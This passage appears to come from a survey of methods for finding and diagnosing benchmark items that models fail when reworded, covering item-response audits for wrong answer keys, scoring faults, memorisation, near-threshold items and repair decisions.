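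Shrinkage can go too far when a few items are extreme. With the same numbers, an item that fails 19 of 20 variants gets an adjusted rate of 52 per cent, though an item with a true rate of 52 per cent would almost never fail 19 times. The common distribution doesn't allow for such an item. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, uses a hierarchical model that deliberately pulls the most extreme difficulties back. In 54.7 per cent of its combinations of language model and task, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which would otherwise push the estimated difficulty towards infinity. Because of this shrinkage, the paper doesn't interpret the size of the most extreme difficulties. To find a handful of very bad items, it's better to assume two groups, ordinary and sensitive, or to rely on the second round.

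Educational testing has had models for reworded items for decades. Test publishers "clone" items to save the cost of writing new ones, but the clones of an item can turn out easier or harder than one another. *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (Glas and van der Linden, 2003) proposed a two-level model that gives each family of clones its own distribution of difficulty and other properties. *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (Glas, 2005) describes each clone's properties as a draw from a normal distribution attached to the parent item. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) applied a hierarchical model to families generated from a set of design rules, a setup very close to a template, in which the items in a family should differ only on the surface.

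In a benchmark, the parent is the base item and the clones are its variants. The centre of a family's difficulty distribution shows how hard the item is, and the width shows how much the wording matters, so an unstable item has a wide distribution. An original-only item may have variants that are all equally hard and a parent that is much easier than any of them. The benchmark designer has to give the original wording its own term in the statistical model, or the model will treat it as one more clone.

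Exams also have many test takers, so these statistical models can separate a person's ability from an item's difficulty. A designer who tests one language model can only estimate how often that model fails each item.

### Items that better models get wrong

Several recent audits look for bad items using only answers to the original wording, so they miss an original-only item if its answer key is sound. But they can find wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults, which also produce strange results when a designer rewords the item.

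Most of these audits compare strong models with weak ones. A model that does well on the whole benchmark should also do better than weaker models on each question. If the best models get a question wrong and weaker ones get it right, the answer key may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions whose marks correlated poorly with the marks on other questions, across dozens of models. They gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and the reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84 per cent. On GSM8K, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid while preparing a cleaned "platinum" version. The correlations found more of these invalid questions than the variance in the models' answers did, but no single signal found them all.

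A high success rate at finding faulty questions means less when faults are common. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$7.00" when the answer key had 7. Checking questions at random would also have found many of these.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a more elaborate test on the same idea. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three contain factual questions, and four ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. Item response theory estimates the ability of the test takers together with the properties of each item. In Land and Bikel's version, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

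*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. θ is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, *c*, is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling, *d*, is the probability for a very strong one.

They first estimated the models' abilities using only items on which better models did better, so that wrong keys wouldn't distort the estimates. Then they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling *d* at 1 and once at 0. A better model is more likely to match the key when *d* = 1, but when *d* = 0 the formula becomes *c* × (1 − σ), which makes a better model less likely to match it. They flagged an item if the second curve fit the answers better.

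This flagged 874 items, of which 81 per cent had a wrong key or no single best answer. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95 per cent had wrong keys. One flagged item was about business etiquette in Japan, and the benchmark marked as better the response that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

These percentages come from verdicts by GPT-5.4, a language model that read arguments from strong models on both sides. This is a weaker check than Truong and colleagues' human reviewers, because GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the models whose disagreement got the items flagged. Land and Bikel reran the analysis without GPT-5.4 among the 114 models and got nearly the same ranking, but they point out that this doesn't rule out errors that strong models share. They also read the top items themselves and agreed with many of the verdicts, though GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted the answer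 key when the question had no clear answer.

Model-made verdicts can differ a lot from human ones. For *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of software bugs, GPT-5.6 Terra checked all the reference entries, and people checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts. Of those 100, the model rejected 17 and the people rejected 12, with only six in common. *PROBE* involved a different task and procedure, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4's labels are as unreliable.

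GPT-5.4 also found faults in about 3 per cent of the unflagged items, which is roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 faulty items among the flagged ones. By this count, the method flagged a little over half of the faulty items.

Some faults don't appear as differences between models. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't distinguish between models. Most were easy, but on 27 every model disagreed with the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel had to inspect those 27 by hand.

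The method can also flag sound questions. It flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA. Land and Bikel assumed the GPQA answer keys were correct because experts had written and checked them. On those six questions, weak models seemed to guess while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key.

A designer with fewer models may not need the curves. The table compares Land and Bikel's method with a simple count of how often the ten best models miss each question. Each figure is the share of a method's 100 most suspicious items that had wrong answer keys, according to GPT-5.4.

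| Models in the panel | Item response theory (%) | Misses by the ten best models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98 | 89 |
| 57 | 97 | 88 |
| 29 | 90 | 86 |
| 15 | 85 | 85 |
| 7 | 71 | 75 |

With 15 models the two are about equal, and with seven the count does slightly better (it then uses all seven).

A designer could run the same comparison on variants. A variant that strong models fail more often than weak ones probably has a wrong answer key, and its failures shouldn't count against the base item. Land and Bikel tested only published benchmark items, so the precision of this check on reworded questions is unknown.

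### Six models in order

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used only six models, with 20 answers from each to every question. They ranked the models by accuracy on the benchmark and tracked how the number of correct answers to each question changed from the weakest model to the strongest. A question's capability boundary is where the answers change from mostly wrong to mostly right along this ranking. Its position shows how strong a model has to be to usually answer correctly, and its width shows how gradual the change is.

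A separate test looks for questions on which accuracy falls as models get stronger. In one GSM8K problem, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key gives 360 because whoever wrote the solution counted three hours instead of 15. The six Qwen3 models, from weakest to strongest, matched the key 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times out of 20.

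Hu and colleagues fit the closest pattern in which accuracy never falls, which here is a flat line at 23 per cent, the average of all six rates. They then use a likelihood ratio to measure how much worse this line explains the results than the six separate rates do. For Vince's reports, the statistic is 81.1. To see how large the statistic can get by chance, they simulate results in which accuracy never truly falls. They flag a question if chance would produce a statistic as large as its own no more than 5 per cent of the time. For this question, the estimated chance is about 0.0005 per cent, the lowest their simulations can give.

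The share of flagged questions varied widely with the benchmark and the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 models (%) | Qwen2.5 models (%) | Mixed families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3 | 48.2 | 57.6 |
| MMLU | 31.8 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| TriviaQA | 25.3 | 25.8 | 37.0 |
| PopQA | 20.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K | 8.9 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
| MATH | 8.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

It is hard to believe that more than half of GPQA is faulty. The two smallest Qwen3 models got 29 and 30 per cent of its four-option questions right, close to guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer may still choose the same option nearly every time, so one weak model can score 19 out of 20 on a question while another scores 4 out of 20. This probably explains many of the flags. The GSM8K row also shows that a flag can depend on which models the designer uses.

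The 5 per cent limit on false flags applies to each question separately, with no correction for testing thousands of them. With the Qwen2.5 models, the test flagged 3.8 per cent of GSM8K questions, fewer than the limit would allow by chance alone. The limit is a worst case and the real rate of false flags is probably lower, but a flag near the threshold is weak evidence. The result for Vince's reports is extreme enough that it would remain significant after a correction for all 1,317 questions.

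Using fewer answers makes the flags less stable. With five answers per model instead of 20, the decision to flag or not stayed the same for only 64.8 per cent of GPQA questions. With 15 answers, it stayed the same for 89.8 per cent. On GSM8K, five answers gave the same decision as 20 for 94.0 per cent of questions, but never flagging any question would have done so for 91.1 per cent.

Hu and colleagues inspected examples and found real faults, but they didn't measure what share of the flags were correct or how many faulty questions the test missed. The test misses any question that all six models always get wrong, because their accuracy on it stays at zero and so never falls.

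### Replacing the wrong options

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, took 1,000 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and used the probabilities that three small open models gave to the options A to D. For each question, they computed the probability of the model's chosen option and the normalized residual entropy, which measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options. If a model gives its choice 70 per cent, the entropy is 1 when the other three options get 10 per cent each and 0 when one of them gets the whole remaining 30 per cent.

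Plotting the two numbers gives the "landscape" of a benchmark. The landscape describes whole benchmarks but can't identify bad items, because the three models barely agreed on which questions had high entropy. The average correlation between models was at most 0.18 on any benchmark.

To find individual bad items, Song and Park replaced the wrong options with names of cities such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. This should make the right answer obvious, and average accuracy rose to between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent. Human reviewers then checked the questions that models still got wrong.

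One of these asked for the probability of rolling a three with a six-sided die, and the correct option was "6-Jan" because a spreadsheet had converted 1/6 into a date. But only nine of the 30 remaining failures pointed to a possible fault in the question. The replacement caused the other 21. Fifteen of those questions asked for an exception, such as which option is not part of an atom, so "Paris" was also a correct answer. In the other six, the replacement city happened to fit. For example, one asked where people went to get blowfish, and Tokyo is a reasonable answer.

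Song and Park also compared their flags with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed.

| Signal | Questions flagged | Flawed questions found | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 2 | 2 | 22% |
| City names or GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 4 | 44% |

The higher figure requires a second signal, separate from the probabilities. To provide it, GPT-4o-mini read each question and looked for unclear wording or damaged options. Nine flaws are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent interval is about 3 to 60 per cent for the city names alone and about 14 to 79 per cent for the combination.

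Replacing options with city names can also hide a fault in a question. In an MMLU question that Hu and colleagues flagged, the options include both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", which are two names for the same fallacy, but the answer key lists only the first. Replacing the second with Paris leaves one correct answer, and a model will probably choose it. The same replacement fixes any question with two correct options, which may be one reason the method found so few of the flaws.

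## Working out why a base item fails when reworded

A second round of variants can confirm that a base item is sensitive, but it can't show whether the fault lies in the model, the question or the scoring. If a model fails 19 of an item's 20 variants, the error rate is the same whether the answer key is wrong, the scorer can't parse the replies or the model has only memorized the original wording. The replies are usually more useful than the error rates for finding the cause, so they're worth saving in full. Checks that reuse saved replies take the least work, so it makes sense to do them first.

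### Wrong answer keys

If a base item has a wrong key and the designer copies it into every variant, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on the original and every variant, so the item looks hard rather than sensitive to rewording. An item can look like an original-only item if the template's formula gives the right answer only for the original numbers, as with the baker's program that ignored the rolls she kept. The same pattern would appear if a model had learned a published wrong answer from its training data. It would repeat that answer to the familiar text and be marked right, then work out the true answer to an unfamiliar variant and be marked wrong.

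Replies that agree with one another but not with the key suggest that the key is wrong. The audits with item response theory found that strong models agreeing on a different answer is a useful warning. The decisive test is to have someone solve a variant without seeing the key.

Grading notes can go out of date in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied questions with an unstated condition. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. If the question is changed so that the errand is to buy a gift card there, the right answer is to walk. They found that a language model grading such altered questions marked nearly every correct answer as wrong when its notes still described the original condition.

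### Ambiguous questions

When a question is ambiguous, replies fall into groups that each fit a reasonable reading, and rewording the question can change which reading a model's answer fits. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) planned to accept one answer for each of 30 riddles and one for an altered version of each. While marking, they found that some riddles also had a plain answer and some altered versions also had a trick answer. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella without getting wet. The expected explanation is presumably that it isn't raining, but the umbrella could also be large.

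They marked the replies once with a strict key and once with a permissive key that accepted any valid solution, and their main finding held under both. A designer can do the same for a single item. If the model's error rate on that item drops sharply under the permissive key, ambiguity explains many of the failures.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) rewrote a puzzle whenever a model gave a valid but unintended answer. It also rewrote 43 open-ended puzzles to limit the possible answers, for example by offering three candidates. If a model fails the open question but succeeds on the restricted one, ambiguity is a likely cause of the failure, although the candidates may also have given the model a hint.

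The instruction can be unclear even when the item is clear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. On MMLU, the clearer prompts raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 43.6 to 57.0 per cent and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. But when LLaMA-3.2-3B classified the sentiment of film reviews, the clearer prompts lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 77.6 per cent and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 points to 11.9.

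### Correct replies that the scorer rejects

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, give an example of a scoring fault. They tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with a scorer that read only the first character of each reply. One of their prompts asked the models to reason before answering, so the replies began with words such as "The" or "Let". Average accuracy was 79.6 per cent under the other four prompts and 14.2 per cent under this one. All five models scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, which is itself a reason to suspect the scorer.

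Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5 per cent. Another repair, in which each model added a single letter to its finished reasoning, gave 80.8 per cent.

The two repairs gave different results only for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 71.0 and 89.6 per cent. This model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit of 256 tokens, which disrupted the search for a final answer. Replies that all stop at the same length are a sign of a length limit, which can be checked by rerunning them with a higher one. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, mention a well-known case in which Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapse on complex puzzles. Critics pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that token limits may have cut off some answers.

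Large differences remained under the other four prompts. On a sentiment task, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason before it answers, so a scoring fault may well explain much of its gap too.

### How much a tolerant scorer explains

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. They scored the results by the usual rules, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities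 the model gives to the options.

Under this rule, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but across 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the true range is probably 1.7 points. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, though only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

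A judge isn't always necessary. The usual scoring rules for MATH already recognise equivalent expressions, and their results were about as stable as the judge's. A judge can also be sensitive to how its own prompt is worded, which *JudgeSense* (2026) measures. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's prompt cut agreement from 0.89 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

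The weak point in Hua and colleagues' argument is that most of their evidence is averages. They also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 per cent of the questions got the same mark every time, and 52 per cent on GPQA. More than a quarter therefore changed between right and wrong, even though the wording of the questions stayed the same, people did the marking, and the model answered without random sampling. Hua and colleagues still read this as further evidence that templates have little effect.

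Later work by Faghih and colleagues also found unstable items under tolerant scoring. They reworded the questions themselves and treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as identical, but the majority verdict still differed from the original verdict on up to 23 per cent of questions. Rigid scoring therefore doesn't fully explain the sensitive base items, though Hua and colleagues seem to be right that it exaggerates swings in average accuracy. A designer can rescore the saved replies with a tolerant scorer to see which items remain unstable.

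Scoring by probability can also create original-only items. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a model on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, using several phrasings of each answer option and counting only the most probable one. In English, 149 answers changed from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. Some of the 149 had originally been right because the correct option was short and common, such as "mutualism", which had scored higher than "parasite-host".

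### Memorised answers to familiar wording

Altered versions of famous puzzles are the clearest evidence that models sometimes recall an answer without working it out. Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

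Every model did worse on the easy versions. Accuracy fell from 93.8 to 62.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 86.7 to 59.8 for o1 and from 87.6 to 74.2 for o3. Human annotators found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 replies. In 22 of those, the answer was wrong and the solution almost exactly matched the original puzzle's. Checking only final answers can miss this kind of reuse. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the original proof and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

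These edits change the right answer, so they don't preserve the meaning, and a model could fail because it can't solve the easy puzzle either. Malek and colleagues therefore wrote a third version of 64 puzzles, with the same logic as the easy version but in an unfamiliar setting. In one puzzle, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models they tested did better on this version than on the easy one with the familiar wording. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 per cent, o1 from 50 to 59 and o3 from 75 to 80. o3's gain is only about three puzzles, so it is weak evidence on its own, but every model's score rose.

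A designer who copies this method shouldn't keep only the altered puzzles that a model failed, since some of those failures will be due to chance.

Fascendini and colleagues found the same effect in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. On average, the nine models solved 84.9 per cent of the riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5 per cent of the riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions. No model used extended reasoning, which might have narrowed the gap.

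They also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the higher its odds of solving it (odds ratio 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the altered version (0.76). This is stronger evidence of memorisation than a gap in average accuracy, because it's hard to see what else would help with a riddle and hurt with its altered version. However, a model that can't continue a riddle's text may still have memorised the answer.

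### Harder arithmetic

New numbers can make an item fail because the arithmetic is harder, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each step goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, a five-step calculation fails 5 per cent of the time and a fifty-step one 39 per cent. Malek and colleagues saw this kind of decline in tasks that are tedious but not difficult. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when counting a single word in a short passage, but 30 per cent when counting six different words in a longer one.

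A correct method with a wrong sum is the sign of this cause. To distinguish it from memorisation, the designer can change the words and the numbers independently. The table shows the expected results for the baker problem.

| Story | Rolls or bulbs, number kept, bag size | Correct answer | If arithmetic is the cause | If memorisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker packing rolls | 50, 2, 6 | 8 | Right | Right |
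| Gardener packing bulbs | 50, 2, 6 | 8 | Right | Often wrong |
| Baker packing rolls | 44, 2, 7 | 6 | Right | Often 8, the old answer |
| Baker packing rolls | 8,635, 47, 76 | 113 | Often wrong | Often 8, the old answer |

Letting the model use a calculator is another test. If the failures disappear, the arithmetic was the problem.

### Items near the threshold

Some items have nothing wrong with them, but the model only just gets them right or wrong. A simple model of this treats every wording of an item as having a score,

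score = μ + σ*z*,

and the answer is right when the score is positive. The margin μ shows how comfortably the language model answers a typical wording. The wording effect σ*z* differs from one wording to the next, where *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The item error rate is the chance that *z* falls below −μ/σ.

| Margin μ | Item error rate | Expected errors in 20 variants |
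|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2% | About 0 or 1 |
| 0.5σ | 31% | About 6 |
| −1.5σ | 93% | About 19 |

All three items respond to rewording equally strongly, since σ is the same. They differ only in how close they are to the threshold, so that closeness may be enough to explain why an item is unstable.

The typing-error experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this model. Most of the changes from right to wrong came from questions with small margins, and heavier errors produced more of these changes, as a larger σ would. In one question, which comes down to dividing 30,000 by 10 twice, removing a few accents changed the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to the right answer, but not the option it chose. Removing more accents made it choose a wrong option.

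A designer who has the model's answer probabilities can measure margins directly. Checking the model's uncertainty on a single run takes less computation and can also show which items may fail when reworded. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) measured entropy, or how evenly a medical image-and-text model spread its probability over the answers. An item whose answer flipped under rewording had higher entropy than a stable item in about 82 per cent of comparisons.

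Wording effects don't always average out to zero, although this simple model assumes they do. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated text to yes-or-no questions about images. They defined the margin *m* as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that the text changed it to roughly *am* + *b*. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects are in a picture, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. A "yes" therefore became a "no" unless its original margin was above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. The text pushed nearly all the answers towards "no", but only those with small margins flipped.

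A template can have the same kind of general effect. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an example using moral dilemmas with no answer key. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

### Why solved originals include lucky ones

In the threshold model, a language model still correctly answers an item with a margin of −1.5σ in 7 per cent of wordings, and the original is sometimes one of them. If a designer chooses base items because the language model solves the originals, the benchmark will include these lucky cases, and the language model will fail almost every variant of them.

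Suppose there are 1,000 candidate items, and the original wording of each is no easier or harder than any other.

| Margin | Candidates | Solved in the original wording | Expected failures on one new variant each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 600 | 586 | 13 |
| 0.5σ | 200 | 138 | 43 |
| −1.5σ | 200 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 738 (rounded) | 68 |

Accuracy on all 1,000 candidates is 74 per cent in any wording, but on the 738 selected items it appears to fall from 100 to 91 per cent when the designer rewords them. The 13 lucky items are less than 2 per cent of the selection but account for 18 per cent of the errors. They look exactly like original-only items, and a quarter of them would fail all 20 variants, so failing every variant doesn't prove that the model memorised the original.

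The simplest way to avoid this is to select items without looking at the tested model's answers. If that isn't possible, the designer can select items using the model's answers to the original wording, then use a fresh rewording as the baseline.

Without selection, rewording should turn as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, provided the original wording isn't special. Comparing the two counts is a useful check on the whole benchmark. Faghih and colleagues found equal numbers of gains and losses for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, which fits the threshold model. Their GSM8K results fit it less well, because average accuracy across all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the originals for all 13 models.

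Either memorisation or faulty paraphrases could explain that drop. GPT-4.1 got 94.0 per cent of the originals right and averaged 89.7 per cent across all wordings, but its majority verdict was right on 93.6 per cent of the problems. If many items had failed under nearly every rewording, the majority-verdict score would have fallen too, so most of the extra errors must be scattered over problems that the model usually solves.

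### A real gap in ability

Some items fail because the model can't reliably do what they require. These items can be recognized by a margin well below zero in every wording, including clear and unfamiliar ones with easy numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested seven open models on the car-wash question. Six of them preferred the wrong answer, walking, in all six phrasings, with average margins between 2.2 and 13.8 on a log-odds scale. Across this question and two similar scenarios, those six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right. Such an item normally looks hard, and it looks sensitive to rewording only if the original wording happened to produce the right answer.

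A model can also answer correctly without using the decisive fact. To test for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a tiny edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the unstated condition and reverses the best choice. Claude Opus 4.6 always made the right choice when the condition applied, but still made that choice, now the wrong one, in 18 per cent of trials when it didn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92 and 31 per cent. A model that always recommends driving will pass the car-wash question in any wording, so only a paired question with the opposite answer can show whether its answer depends on the condition.

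The surrounding prompt can also cause a failure. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials with only a short instruction to reason in a structured way, but in none of 20 trials when the same instruction was inside a long production prompt. A designer who tried only the long prompt would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

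Even after these checks, "can't do the task" may be too vague an explanation. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most tests of rewording also require subject knowledge, multi-step reasoning and the ability to ignore distractions. A failure could come from any of these.

### Looking for causes inside the model

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to trace failures to particular parts of three small open models. They made one variant of each of 677 GSM8K problems, either by changing the names or by writing numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but not the variant. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1 per cent of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8 per cent.

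These rates are surprisingly high. When only the number format changed, Mistral-7B flipped from right to wrong on 63.1 per cent of all pairs, so it must have failed on at least that share of the problems it had originally solved. A scoring fault could explain part of this. A model given "5 dollars" may answer "18 dollars", and a strict scorer would reject that if the key is 18. Rescoring the replies would show how many flips arose this way. The count also leaves out variants that turned a wrong answer right, so it can't show how many flips occurred only because the items were near the model's threshold.

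Han and colleagues used the "logit lens", which converts a model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token, to find where the predictions for the original and the variant first differ. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, this happened at layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and 11.6 for the others. They also computed how steadily the difference grew in later layers, but this measure is a poor way to predict which items will fail. It ranked a flipped problem above an unflipped one 68 per cent of the time for Mistral-7B, 59 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 56 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

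For 60 flips per model, they then used activation patching, copying internal states from the run on the original into the run on the variant wherever the two texts differed. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that Llama's failures are localised and that the other two models' failures are spread widely through the network.

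Another experiment makes that conclusion less certain. Switching off one component of a single layer restored the right answer for 29 of Qwen's 60 flips, even though copying states from the successful run had restored none. The component may have caused the failure, but almost any disturbance can change the answer to a near-threshold item, and trying all 28 layers gives each item 28 chances to change back.

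The best repair adjusted the model's internal states using the average difference between originals and variants. It fixed 12.2 per cent of Llama's flips, 7.2 per cent of Qwen's and 5.2 per cent of Mistral's. Han and colleagues take this order as support for their classification, but with only three models it could reflect many other differences between them. Rewording the question again might fix more failures. In the invented example with 738 selected items, another rewording would restore the right answer for 63 per cent of them. The study gives some idea of where failures arise in three small models, but a designer can't yet use it to work out why a particular base item fails.

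### Causes, signs and tests

An item can have several causes at once, so removing one may not make it stable. The table puts the cheaper checks first.

| Cause | Sign in the results | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer rejects correct replies | Accuracy below chance, or failures tied to one format | Rescore the same replies with a tolerant scorer, and read a sample. |
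| Length limit | Replies stop at the same length without a final answer | Rerun with a higher limit. |
| Wrong answer key | Replies agree with one another but not with the key | Have someone solve the variant without seeing the key. |
| Ambiguous question | Replies form groups that fit different readings | Mark with a permissive key, then add a clause that rules out all but one reading. |
| Harder arithmetic | Correct method, wrong sum, more errors with larger numbers | Restore numbers of the original size in the new wording, or allow a calculator. |
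| Memorised answer | Original nearly always right, most rewordings wrong, old answer given after a fact changes | Change one fact so that the answer changes, and put the same logic in unfamiliar words. |
| Near the threshold | Mixed results across wordings, small margin or high uncertainty | Run each variant several times, measure the margin, and compare gains with losses. |
| Lucky original | Original right, nearly all variants wrong, no sign of memorisation | Try slight edits of the original and fresh wordings, and check whether the designer selected items that the model had solved. |
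| Real gap in ability | Wrong in clear, unfamiliar wordings with easy numbers and under several surrounding prompts | Use pairs in which a small edit reverses the right answer. |

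## Repairing, removing or keeping a sensitive item

What to do with a sensitive item depends on why it fails. The designer can correct the answer key, rewrite the item, delete it, report it separately or keep it, and can also change how the score combines the items. Repairing a fault in the benchmark makes the score more accurate, but deleting a sound question because a model keeps failing it only hides the failures.

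| Diagnosed cause | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fault or length limit | Fix the program or raise the limit, then rescore every item for every model | The item itself is sound |
| Wrong answer key | Correct the key, or the formula in the template, and rescore | The question still tests what it should |
| One faulty variant | Delete the variant and keep the base item | The other variants are still good evidence |
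| Ambiguity that a short clause would remove | Rewrite the item and make new variants | The edit is small enough to check |
| Ambiguity or contradiction with no small repair | Delete the item from the score and archive it | A larger rewrite would produce a different question |
| Harder arithmetic | Report those variants separately | They test calculation as well as rewording |
| Memorised answer | Keep the variants and report the original separately | The variants show what the model can work out |
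| Near the threshold, or a lucky original | Keep the item and use a fresh rewording as the baseline | Nothing is wrong with the item |
| Real gap in ability | Keep the item | It measures what the benchmark is for |
| Unknown | Set the item aside and publish its results separately | Keeping or deleting it would be a guess |

### Cleaning fifteen older benchmarks

When models score about 95 per cent on a benchmark, researchers often assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave several leading models questions from fifteen older benchmarks and read every question that at least one model got wrong.

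They corrected the answer key when a sound question had a wrong answer, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, since many of these had no simple repair. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". They called the revised benchmarks "platinum", meaning that a perfect score should be possible.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Key corrected | Errors per model before | Errors per model after |
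|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions caused most of the errors on SVAMP, about half of those on GSM8K and few of those on Winograd, so a designer can't safely assume that the last errors on a benchmark are all noise.

The 24 models, none newer than January 2025, still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. On the 274 remaining GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, o1 made two at its highest reasoning setting, and Mistral Small made 19. One Winograd question describes someone stirring coffee with a pen and asks what "it" refers to in "because it got full of ink". The answer is the coffee, but most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered incorrectly.

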